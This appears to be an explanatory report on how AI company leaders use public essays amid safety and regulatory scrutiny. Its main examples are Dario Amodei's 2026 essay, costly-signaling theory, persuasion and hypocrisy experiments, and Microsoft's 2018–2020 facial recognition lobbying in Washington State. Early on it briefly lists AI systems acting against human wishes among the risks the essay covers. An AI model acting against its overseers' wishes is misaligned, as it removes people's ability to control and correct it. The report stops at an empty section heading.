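# How AI companies use executive essays under safety and regulatory scrutiny, and when the essays help or hurt credibility

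## What executive essays are for and why readers doubt them

An executive essay is a signed text by a company's founder or senior leader, published for the general public and not only for customers or regulators. In the AI industry, these essays are usually about the danger of the author's own technology and the laws the author wants passed or blocked. Microsoft's leaders began publishing them about facial recognition in 2018, and OpenAI's leaders about licensing in 2023. Many of the authors now run companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

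AI companies publish executive essays while legislators draft rules for them and reporters, courts and rivals scrutinize their conduct. The essays are worth reading because the companies' leaders know things about the technology that outsiders cannot easily check. But those leaders also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what readers believe, so readers have good reason to be careful.

### The launch of "The Adolescence of Technology"

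Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. The essay is about 20,000 words long, with 46 footnotes, and covers five kinds of risk: AI systems acting against human wishes, misuse by individuals (above all to make biological weapons), misuse by governments or companies to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee. It appeared on his personal blog, but he thanks eight named readers and "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on drafts.

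The news site Axios had a copy of Amodei's essay before publication. This gave its reporters time to read a text that nobody could read properly on deadline, and it let one outlet choose how the argument was first presented to many people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented the essay as a warning to the world. It included long extracts on job losses, terrorism, authoritarian states and the power of AI companies themselves, but none on the laws Amodei wanted.

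Other outlets covered the essay quickly. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, published an analysis by early afternoon, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) followed that evening. *Fortune* ran two stories on the Tuesday, less than an hour apart. Amodei also discussed the essay on NBC's *Top Story*, in an interview that Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026) summarises.

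Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, pointed out that Amodei had been making most of the essay's warnings for years. The week before the essay came out, Amodei repeated at Davos his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but a speech by President Trump crowded it out of the news. The same warning drew the headlines when it appeared in the essay.

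### Five audiences for one text

A company facing new rules writes first for lawmakers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in one of the *Fortune* stories, described the essay as an appeal to US policymakers and industry. Amodei wants a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and laws that make large AI developers disclose their safety practices, modeled on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That winter, some in Washington wanted preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. Trump had signed an executive order to hamper state regulation of AI the month before the essay appeared, according to The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

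An author cannot control what lawmakers take from an essay. Frazier's (2026) Lawfare analysis, *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, used Amodei's remarks about humility and light-touch rules to criticise state bills that Amodei had not mentioned, such as proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots periodically remind users that they are using AI. Frazier also questioned a point Amodei was proud of, that SB 53 and RAISE exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the regulatory burden.

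Few members of the public will read 38 pages, as Frazier said. Most learn about the essay through news stories, television and social media. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz linked to one summary with about three million views. He guessed that Amodei was writing for people who know the basics, have not thought hard about the subject and will listen because of who is speaking. Reaching the public this way is outside lobbying, an attempt to change policy through public opinion and the press. Amodei observes in a footnote that the public already worries about AI more than policymakers do, though partly about the wrong things, such as water use, and that this worry has not yet changed policy much. An essay can try to turn existing concern into support for particular laws.

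There is less direct evidence that the essays are meant for recruits. Amodei left OpenAI after clashing with its chief executive, Sam Altman, over direction and safeguards, and then helped found Anthropic. A researcher with similar worries may want to know what Anthropic's leaders believe before taking a job there. Amodei praises the researchers who have devoted their careers to understanding and steering AI, and mentions that staff have pledged company shares worth billions to charity. How many people an essay recruits is unknown.

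The evidence is better for business customers. Kahn reported that Anthropic's attention to safety had helped it win large corporate clients, because many measures meant to prevent catastrophe also make a model more reliable and easier to control. Amodei repeatedly mentions Claude's "constitution", the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, and Kahn noted that the document also helps set Claude apart from competing products.

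Investors were also reading the essay. That same week, Anthropic was in talks to raise $25 billion or more at a valuation of $350 billion, according to The Irish Times. Amodei writes that people had warned that criticising government policy could bring unfavourable treatment, yet Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. This does not show that speaking out helped, since the company's products and sales were improving at the same time, but it does give nervous shareholders evidence that speaking out had not been ruinous.

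### Other ways to reach the same people

An executive has more control over an essay than over congressional testimony. The executive chooses the essay's question, length and publication date, and nobody interrupts. In testimony, lawmakers choose the questions and can follow up, and a witness who knowingly misleads Congress risks prosecution. Press releases are usually written in the company's voice and announce something, such as a product or a partnership, whereas an essay sets out one person's reasoning at length under that person's name, so a later change of course is more embarrassing.

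Inside lobbying is private contact with lawmakers and officials, such as closed meetings and sharing draft bill text. It can change a rule with little public record. In June 2026 a US executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Someone who read only what companies publish could easily have missed the change.

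Companies often use both routes at once. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported SB 53 and RAISE and helped craft them, and he mentions the exemption for smaller firms as one thing it cared about. Readers learn very little else about which clauses the company wanted.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere speaker can make as easily as a sincere one. A company can publish a page urging caution whether or not it fears what its models might do, so the page is weak evidence that it does. A costly signal is an act or commitment that a sincere speaker would find worth the sacrifice and an insincere one mostly would not.

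The theory developed around disputes between states. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* uses the example of economic sanctions. Weak governments gain by pretending to be resolute, which makes tough words less believable. Sanctions are a more credible signal because they also hurt the country that imposes them, and only a government that cares about the issue will accept that loss.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek had set out earlier.

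| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example from the CSET paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only on breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over a period | Continuing to account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose inner workings people can interpret |

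The idea of tied hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state becomes more believable when it makes backing down impossible or too damaging (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). AI companies have a version of this in the if-then commitment (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and promises specific protections if a model reaches it. How strongly the promise binds depends on the penalty for breaking it, which may be only a few bad headlines for a company that can rewrite its own policy. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth is also a promise of this kind until they donate the money.

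Anthropic runs filters on some models to block help with biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running certain models. This is an installment cost, which the company pays for as long as the filters stay on. Amodei concedes that no company is required to keep them on. Withholding a product is similar, since the lost sales add up over time. *Decoding Intentions*, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, credited Anthropic with delaying Claude until a competitor had released something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* records that the company still published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected partners access. Withholding the model cost Anthropic revenue, but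 the announcement also showed potential customers how capable its models had become.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Companies are harder to read because safety work can also help sell a product, so even an insincere company can have a reason to do it, and outsiders cannot easily work out the net cost. By this logic, reducible costs should be the weakest of the four signals. But in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) found in experiments that all four could improve credibility when the costs were high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This research is about international relations, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to companies.

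An executive essay is mostly cheap talk, but it ties the company's hands a little because it puts dated claims on the record for others to check. Kahn checked Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months, and found it roughly right for Anthropic but wrong for most other businesses, where the share was 20% to 40%. Essays can also lose a company political goodwill. Amodei had already clashed over regulation with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, though the sixfold rise in Anthropic's valuation suggests the company had not been hurt much so far.

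*Decoding Intentions* compared ChatGPT's release unfavorably with Claude's while Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, relaying a *New York Times* report, described an email in which Altman reprimanded Toner and complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Axios (2023) listed the paper among the sources of tension before the board briefly removed Altman that November. Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned.

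### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much a reader should learn from each kind of signal. All the figures in it are made up.

Suppose a reader thinks a company is 50% likely to be sincere about safety. Out of 200 such companies, 100 would be sincere and 100 insincere. Suppose also that 90% of the sincere companies publish an essay about risk, and that 80% of the insincere ones do too, because essays are easy to produce and good for a company's image. That makes 170 essays, 90 of them from sincere companies, so an essay raises the reader's estimate from 50% to about 53%.

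Now suppose the company takes a costly step, such as shelving a profitable model, and that sincere companies do this 60% of the time and insincere ones 10%. Seventy companies take the step, 60 of them sincere, so the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere rises to about 86%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the reader's starting estimate, *s* the share of sincere companies that send the signal and *i* the share of insincere ones that do, the new estimate is

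*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*).

The ratio of *s* to *i* is what counts, and it is 1.125 for the essay and 6 for the step. Better prose doesn't raise this ratio if insincere companies can hire good writers too.

With the same numbers, 10 sincere companies and 20 insincere ones publish nothing, so a reader who sees no essay from a company should lower the estimated chance that it is sincere from 50% to about 33%. This is a much larger change than an essay would justify. Once most of an industry publishes essays, a company may write one mainly to avoid standing out.

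Forty sincere companies in the example also decline the costly step. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests this is because even well-intentioned firms may be unable to afford better practices while their competitors skip them. A reader who took every refusal as proof of bad faith would misjudge those 40. Real readers don't reason from such percentages, and it takes experiments to learn how they judge a speaker who has a stake in being believed.

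### Three common readings

People who argue about the motives behind risk essays, as many did over Amodei's later essays on slowing AI development, mostly give one of three explanations. The first is candour, meaning that those closest to the technology are worried and say so. Amodei describes the essay this way, as an attempt to "simply tell the truth". The second is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Frazier raised this danger in warning that high compliance costs favour established companies. The third is product promotion. Quartz leaned towards this view, calling the essay's timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had released an update to Claude the same day.

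## Experiments on how audiences judge an interested speaker

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people respond to speakers who would gain from persuading them. Listeners compare the message with what they expected that person to say. They give a speaker little credit for a self-serving message, but one that goes against the speaker's interests can persuade them even if the speaker has a bad reputation.

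### Speaking against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams ran the classic experiment in 1966. They gave participants an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, and attributed it either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, which would have suited him, almost nobody changed their mind. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

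Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. In knowledge bias, the speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture of the facts. In reporting bias, the speaker knows better but tells the audience what suits the occasion. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some learned that the politician had a business background or was addressing a pro-business crowd, and others learned that the politician had an environmentalist background or was addressing environmentalists. When the speech went against the politician's background or audience, it changed more minds and participants judged the politician less biased.

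Readers can suspect an AI executive of both sincere error and exaggeration. An executive who has worked for years among people who expect AI to transform the world may sincerely overrate it, and one who is raising money has a reason to exaggerate. Evidence of sincerity, even a costly signal, removes only the suspicion of exaggeration, because a sincere person can still be wrong.

Combs and Keller (2010) applied the idea to electoral politics. In all three studies, participants saw a politician either praise an opponent or do something more usual, such as attack the opponent or praise themselves. Participants found the politician who praised an opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for that candidate, whichever party they supported. Combs and Keller tested whether pleasant surprise explained the effect, since people expect politicians to attack.

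In all these experiments the speaker's interest was obvious, as when a criminal talked about the courts, but people disagree about what an AI company wants from a warning. A reader who thinks of risk essays as product promotion will take a warning about dangerously capable models as an advertisement, so the author will gain no credibility and may even lose some. A reader who expects a company to play down the dangers of its own product will be surprised by the same warning, and may trust the author more.

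Specific requests are easier to judge than general warnings. Anthropic's support for SB 53 went at least partly against its interest, since the law's duties fall on large developers like itself. Amodei's call for a ban on selling advanced chips to China is a weaker test, because Anthropic doesn't sell chips and Chinese developers are among its competitors.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

Executives who warn about a race to build powerful AI usually run companies that are in the race. The best evidence on how people judge this sort of mismatch comes from five online studies in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017). The paper proposes that people dislike hypocrites mainly for their deception, because condemning a wrong implies that the speaker doesn't commit it. Inconsistency and weak willpower matter much less on this view.

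The first study had 619 participants and used four short stories, about a runner who might be doping, a student who might be cheating on a chemistry exam, an employee who might miss a deadline and a hiker who might be unfaithful. Participants thought better of characters who condemned the behaviour, but only when they had no information about how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning a wrong did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that". An AI executive who criticises reckless development may likewise gain more trust than one who says that the company is careful, at least until readers learn what the company does.

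In the third study, with 451 participants, every character did something wrong in private, such as downloading music illegally or dodging jury duty. The hypocrites had condemned the behaviour, the liars had denied doing it, and the rest had said nothing. Participants then rated each character's honesty, likeability and general goodness. A later replication with 338 participants used the same stories and rating scales.

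| Average rating (higher is better) | Said nothing | Lied | Condemned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 44.8 | 36.2 | 32.1 |
| Replication | 46.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |

In the original study, liars scored 0.57 standard deviations below the silent wrongdoers, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, and hypocrites scored another 0.26 below the liars. In the replication, people who gave a false impression again scored much lower than people who kept quiet. The extra penalty for hypocrites over liars shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the replication had too few participants to tell whether it is real. The safer conclusion is that hypocritical preaching and lying damage a reputation about equally, and that both damage it more than silence does.

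The fourth study is the most useful for anyone drafting an executive essay. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. Jillian Jordan called the extent of this forgiveness "striking" in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the fifth study, hypocrites instead confessed to a different but equally serious wrong, and the confession did not help them.

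An admission therefore corrects the false impression only if it concerns the thing the speaker is condemning. An executive who warns against racing can correct it by writing "we are racing too, and this is why," but not by admitting that the company was slow to fix a billing problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a relevant but general admission by counting AI companies among the possible dangers.

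These results may not fully apply to AI companies. The participants judged invented people with everyday faults, and the honest hypocrites confessed before anyone caught them. A company often admits a problem only when a reporter is about to publish it, and separate research deals with who breaks bad news first. Readers may also be less forgiving of a company that keeps building a product it says could kill people than of a person who downloads songs.

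Executives' reputation for being clever may also count against them. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judged hypocrites who seemed competent more severely than those who didn't. Participants thought a competent person's failure to live up to their words was more deliberate and more self-interested. This held even when the competence had nothing to do with the hypocritical act.

### Does a chief executive's name add anything?

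Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel ran an experiment using the views of a real chief executive, Apple's Tim Cook, who in 2015 publicly opposed Indiana's religious freedom law. Critics said the law could allow discrimination against gay and lesbian people. The researchers asked nearly 3,400 Americans, recruited by a survey company through hundreds of websites, whether they supported the law. Some respondents answered straight away. Others first read a concern that the law might allow discrimination, attributed to Cook, the chief executive of an Indiana company, the Republican mayor of Indianapolis or nobody in particular.

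The World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016) reports that about half of the people who got no statement about possible discrimination supported the law. Reading such a statement lowered support to about 40%, and it made little difference whether the statement was attributed to Cook, the mayor, or no one.

Learning about Cook's position made supporters of same-sex marriage more likely to say they would buy Apple products, and did not make opponents noticeably less likely to. Chatterji told WRAL TechWire that this sort of activism may be less about changing minds than about "rallying supporters" who then get excited about the products.

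People may not act on their stated intentions, but there is some evidence from actual store visits. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* found that chief executives' public statements on social issues were associated with a 3% increase in visits to the company's stores in Democratic counties and no significant fall in Republican ones. These are correlations, and companies presumably choose when to speak. The evidence is also more mixed than the Apple case suggests, since *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* cites other research in which boycotts reduced sales and employees became less productive.

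Indiana's law had little to do with phones, and Chatterji was interested in Cook's case partly because speaking out seemed to risk losing customers for no business reason. An AI executive who writes about AI regulation has an obvious business reason to do so. That might make the executive less persuasive than Cook was, but the effect on sales could be larger, because corporate buyers care directly about whether a model is safe to use.

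Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested whole op-eds, rather than the sentence or two that Cook's respondents read, on ordinary Americans recruited online and on professionals such as journalists, academics and congressional staff. Each participant in the treatment groups read one of five published op-eds arguing for a libertarian position. Readers moved towards the author's view by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect the change a month later. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts, and the professionals moved only slightly less than the other group.

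An effect of half a point that lasts a month is large for one article. Op-eds can also change trust, not just policy views. In another pair of experiments, a single article about the honesty and integrity of political authorities shifted trust in government by more than the usual gap between Democrats and Republicans. But participants in all these experiments were given the article. Many people only hear about an executive essay second-hand, and for them the better guide is probably the Cook experiment, in which the argument changed opinions and Cook's name added little.

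### Experiments on messages about AI

No experiment published by the start of December 2026 appears to have used an AI executive as the source of a message. The closest, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's effect on the environment or to read nothing. Some texts described benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and others described AI's energy use and emissions. Each version came from either a scientist or a journalist.

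Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. Positive texts raised the rating by 20.5 points and negative texts lowered it by 29.4. These effects differed little by source. Positive texts raised the rating by 20.4 points when they came from a scientist and 20.7 when they came from a journalist, while negative texts lowered it by 28.4 points for a scientist and 30.4 for a journalist.

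Opinions on policy moved less. Negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a similar scale, from an already high 41.7. Positive texts lowered it by 4.2 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The clearest policy effect was on subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, where positive texts raised support by 15.4 points.

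Neither messenger had anything to sell, and the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so the two were close to being the same source. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't care who is talking about AI. An experiment on executive essays would not be difficult or expensive to run. It would give readers the same warning under several names, including the head of an AI company, an academic and a critic of the industry. It would also vary whether the warning came with a request for a law that would cost the company money, and then ask readers what they thought the author wanted.

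The evidence is better on which warnings get a response. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to messages about existential risk, ranking them fourth.

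This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade many people. It also measures what people find compelling, not whether they act on it. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom connected the issue with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers work for campaign organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI risk. In one respect this makes the result more credible, since people worried about extinction would presumably have preferred to find that talking about it works.

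If the ranking is right, the job warnings in an executive essay will get more attention than the extinction warnings. The headlines about *The Adolescence of Technology* roughly fit this pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

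Another criticism of extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. These results suggest that executives who write about extinction don't distract the public from present harms.

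*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development or banning some systems, while people who trusted the government more were more supportive. A company that sincerely wants regulation could therefore weaken support for it by publishing essays that persuade readers the company is responsible, since some of them may decide that the rules are unnecessary.

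The survey can't show that this happens, because people who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies for that reason. Trust was also fairly low by 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did.

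### The airline comparison

By 2026 some commentators were arguing that executives' warnings had damaged the whole industry. In his Fast Company Middle East column *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, Rob Walker complained that AI companies seemed to be trying to out-warn each other. He asked readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on the chance that it would destroy attention spans. He cited a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

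Gioino (2026) makes the argument most fully in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am abandoned this caution in the 1980s, when it publicly insisted that it was secure during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing convinced the industry to permanently stop using the word "safe" in its marketing.

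Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. She argues that a company that presents itself as the safe choice implies that the product is dangerous, and people who aren't following closely assume this is true of every company that sells it. Her example is an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman said he first thought it was satire.

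Gioino connects this to the 2026 polls. Gallup found that nearly half of American adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after rising for two years. Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and that only a small minority expected its effect over the next two decades to be positive. In Quinnipiac's poll, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more people used it.

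Amodei rejected the diagnosis in a long post on X. He wrote that the public had a bad opinion of AI because the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because of warnings from him and other chief executives.

The timing makes it hard to explain the fall in trust by either the industry's warnings or a shortage of benefits. OpenAI's report on misuse of GPT-4 and the open letter comparing AI with nuclear war were among the industry's most alarming statements. Both date from 2023, before the two years in which Gallup found growing trust. If warnings were enough to sour the public, trust should have fallen sooner. A shortage of benefits cannot by itself explain why trust rose and then fell, because AI had not cured many diseases while trust was rising either. Something else must have changed, and the reports of chatbot-linked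 suicides and growing worry about jobs are obvious candidates.

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gives the airline comparison some support. People who read about AI's energy use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity and said they would use AI less, by 9.3 points. Reading about efficient buildings made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, though the two technologies have little in common. People seem to treat AI as a single thing, as Gioino's argument requires. But the texts did not come from a company, so the experiment can't show that one firm's safety talk hurts its rivals.

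The same experiment is only mildly encouraging for Amodei. Reading news of AI's benefits improved people's opinions of its environmental impact and made them more interested in AI appliances, but it did not significantly change how they expected AI to affect their own lives, their work or humanity. Amodei could fairly answer that reading about a benefit is different from receiving one, and that a cure for a disease would impress people more than a better thermostat.

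The history of Pan Am also fits Anthropic less neatly than Gioino suggests. Pan Am told passengers that they were secure, and then a bomb killed 270 people. The research on false signals would predict a harsh reaction to that failed reassurance. In most of what he publishes, Amodei instead tells readers that they are not yet safe. The comparison fits better where Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, because an accident would contradict what it had told its customers.

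Airlines could also stop talking about safety in advertisements because the law required them to explain it on board. AI companies have few such duties, so a company that stopped discussing risk would leave the public with less information. Gioino accepts that Anthropic's approach has worked with engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who take the warnings as a sign of diligence. The company may reasonably decide that these people matter more to it than the general public, but it also needs public support for the laws it wants.

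Amodei is also an interested speaker on this question. If undelivered benefits are to blame, he can keep publishing warnings, and the remedy is to build more AI. The 1966 experiment suggests that he would have been more convincing if he had conceded that his warnings did some of the damage.

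## Microsoft's facial recognition essays and Washington State's law, 2018–2020

In 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published two essays asking governments to regulate facial recognition, which Microsoft sold. Less than sixteen months after the second essay, Microsoft's home state of Washington enacted a law much like the one he had described. The essays, bill drafts and witness lists are all public, so readers can check how much of the law matches his requests and how the match came about.

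### What Smith asked for

Smith wrote the first essay after public criticism of Microsoft's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. In a January 2018 marketing post about the contract, Microsoft had mentioned that ICE might use facial recognition. In June, while the government was separating migrant children from their families at the southern border, a tweet about the post spread widely and critics called on Microsoft to cancel the contract.

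In *Facial recognition technology* (2018), which Microsoft posted on 13 July, Smith replied that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, and that ICE was not using it for facial recognition. He argued that elected governments should regulate companies, not the other way round, and that if one company refused to sell to an agency, a competitor would make the sale. He asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission and listed eight questions for lawmakers, including whether to set minimum accuracy levels and whether companies should need consent before collecting images of people's faces. He also wrote that Microsoft had turned down some customers because of human rights risks. That would be a costly signal, but he gave no names or sums, so readers could not tell how much revenue Microsoft had given up.

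By December, Smith wanted legislation to start in 2019. His second essay, *Facial recognition*, called for laws that would require vendors to open their systems to outside testing, people to review the results before important decisions, and businesses to post notices that they used the technology. Police would need a court order to track a particular person in public, except in an emergency. Smith's answer to his July question about consent suited businesses, since anyone who walked past a notice into a shop would count as having consented. The essay did not ask for a minimum level of accuracy, which he had also raised as a question in July.

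Mandatory testing also suited Microsoft. Smith mentioned that its algorithms had just ranked at or near the top of the 127 tested in a federal evaluation, and he complained that some competitors resisted outside tests.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington answered within a week with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018). The ACLU agreed with Smith about the dangers, but while he wanted rules for how governments could use the technology, it wanted communities to decide first whether governments should use it at all.

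### The bill that failed in 2019

Senator Reuven Carlyle's SB 5376, the Washington Privacy Act, combined consumer privacy rights with rules on facial recognition. Microsoft helped draft it, according to *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a WIRED article republished by MacSurfer. GeekWire reported that Smith expected the law to become a global standard in practice because it would bind both Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon, one of Microsoft's biggest rivals, would therefore have had to follow rules that Microsoft helped write. Smith compared opposing outside tests to a carmaker objecting to airbag tests, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill*.

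A rival bill, HB 1654, proposed a moratorium on government use until the attorney general had reported on whether accuracy varied by race, gender or age, a task force had studied the consequences, and the legislature had passed suitable restrictions. A Microsoft attorney told the committee that the bill would block beneficial uses, according to Biometric Update. At Davos that January, Smith declined to support a moratorium on police use when the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini asked him about one. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) shows that all nine committee members who signed it backed the bill, but only after replacing the moratorium with a requirement to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data.

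SB 5376 passed the Senate 46–1. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019) describes how a House committee then rewrote it. Under the new version, companies would have had to show through independent tests, before using facial recognition, that its accuracy did not vary by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. They would also have needed actual consent and could not have used the technology to make decisions with legal effects. The committee also removed a ban on private lawsuits. Microsoft had testified for the Senate bill in March, but its representative was listed as an opponent at the next committee's hearing in April.

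The dispute showed how limited Smith's request for testing was. He wanted a law that let outsiders test a product and publish the results, leaving customers to decide how to respond. The House wanted a product to pass the test before anyone used it. Microsoft's objection was reasonable, because a rule against any variation may be impossible to meet.

In *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019), Microsoft blamed House proposals that it said would have blocked many uses of facial recognition, even to respond to an imminent terrorist threat when there was no time to get a court order. The version the House technology committee passed allowed emergency use where there was a risk of death, so Microsoft may have had a different draft in mind.

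House leaders tried to rescue the bill by removing its text and inviting a small group to write a replacement. HeraldNet's *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a business association met seven legislators behind closed doors five times in three days. Nobody invited the consumer, civil rights or police groups that had opposed the bill. One of the legislators, Zack Hudgins, kept sending the drafts to people outside the meetings. The talks produced no agreement, and the bill died in April.

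### SB 6280 and its sponsor

In 2020 the bill's supporters split it into two bills. SB 6281 covered businesses, and SB 6280 covered state and local agencies, including the police. Microsoft publicly backed both.

The lead sponsor of SB 6280, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a program manager at Microsoft. Washington's legislature is part-time, so some members keep other jobs. Nguyen said the bill came from his own concern about misuse, not from his employer. He also said that he had three children and a mortgage, and that the bill would need many votes besides his. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists only two witnesses in favour at the January hearing, Nguyen and Microsoft's Ryan Harkins. The ACLU testified against the bill because it wanted a moratorium, while the police chiefs and Motorola, which sells surveillance systems, found parts of it too strict. Six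 weeks later, Nguyen and a Microsoft representative were again the only supporters to testify, this time before the House technology committee.

The ACLU of Washington objected that agencies could use facial recognition to deny people housing, health care, or food and water, as long as a person reviewed the decision. It thought this review was a weak safeguard because people tend to defer to a computer's answer. It also said that scanning a crowd at a stadium or a place of worship could fall outside the warrant rule. San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already banned their own agencies from using the technology. By the time Washington's law passed, at least seven US cities had blocked government use, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*.

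The House again toughened the bill. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House version required a warrant for almost any surveillance and made agencies suspend existing systems until they complied. It also covered businesses and let people sue them for at least $7,500 per violation. One witness complained that the testing rule would disadvantage small developers, whose products were often not publicly available. This complaint reflects the usual worry about regulatory capture, though the witness asked only for another way to satisfy the rule.

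The Senate refused the House's changes, and negotiators from the two chambers wrote a compromise, which passed on 12 March by 53–43 in the House and 27–21 in the Senate. Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a bill for a three-year moratorium, called it "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. The companion bill on businesses failed (Pozza and Garriott, 2020, *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills*). Governor Jay Inslee signed SB 6280 on 31 March but vetoed its task force, which would have included community representatives.

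### The essay and the statute side by side

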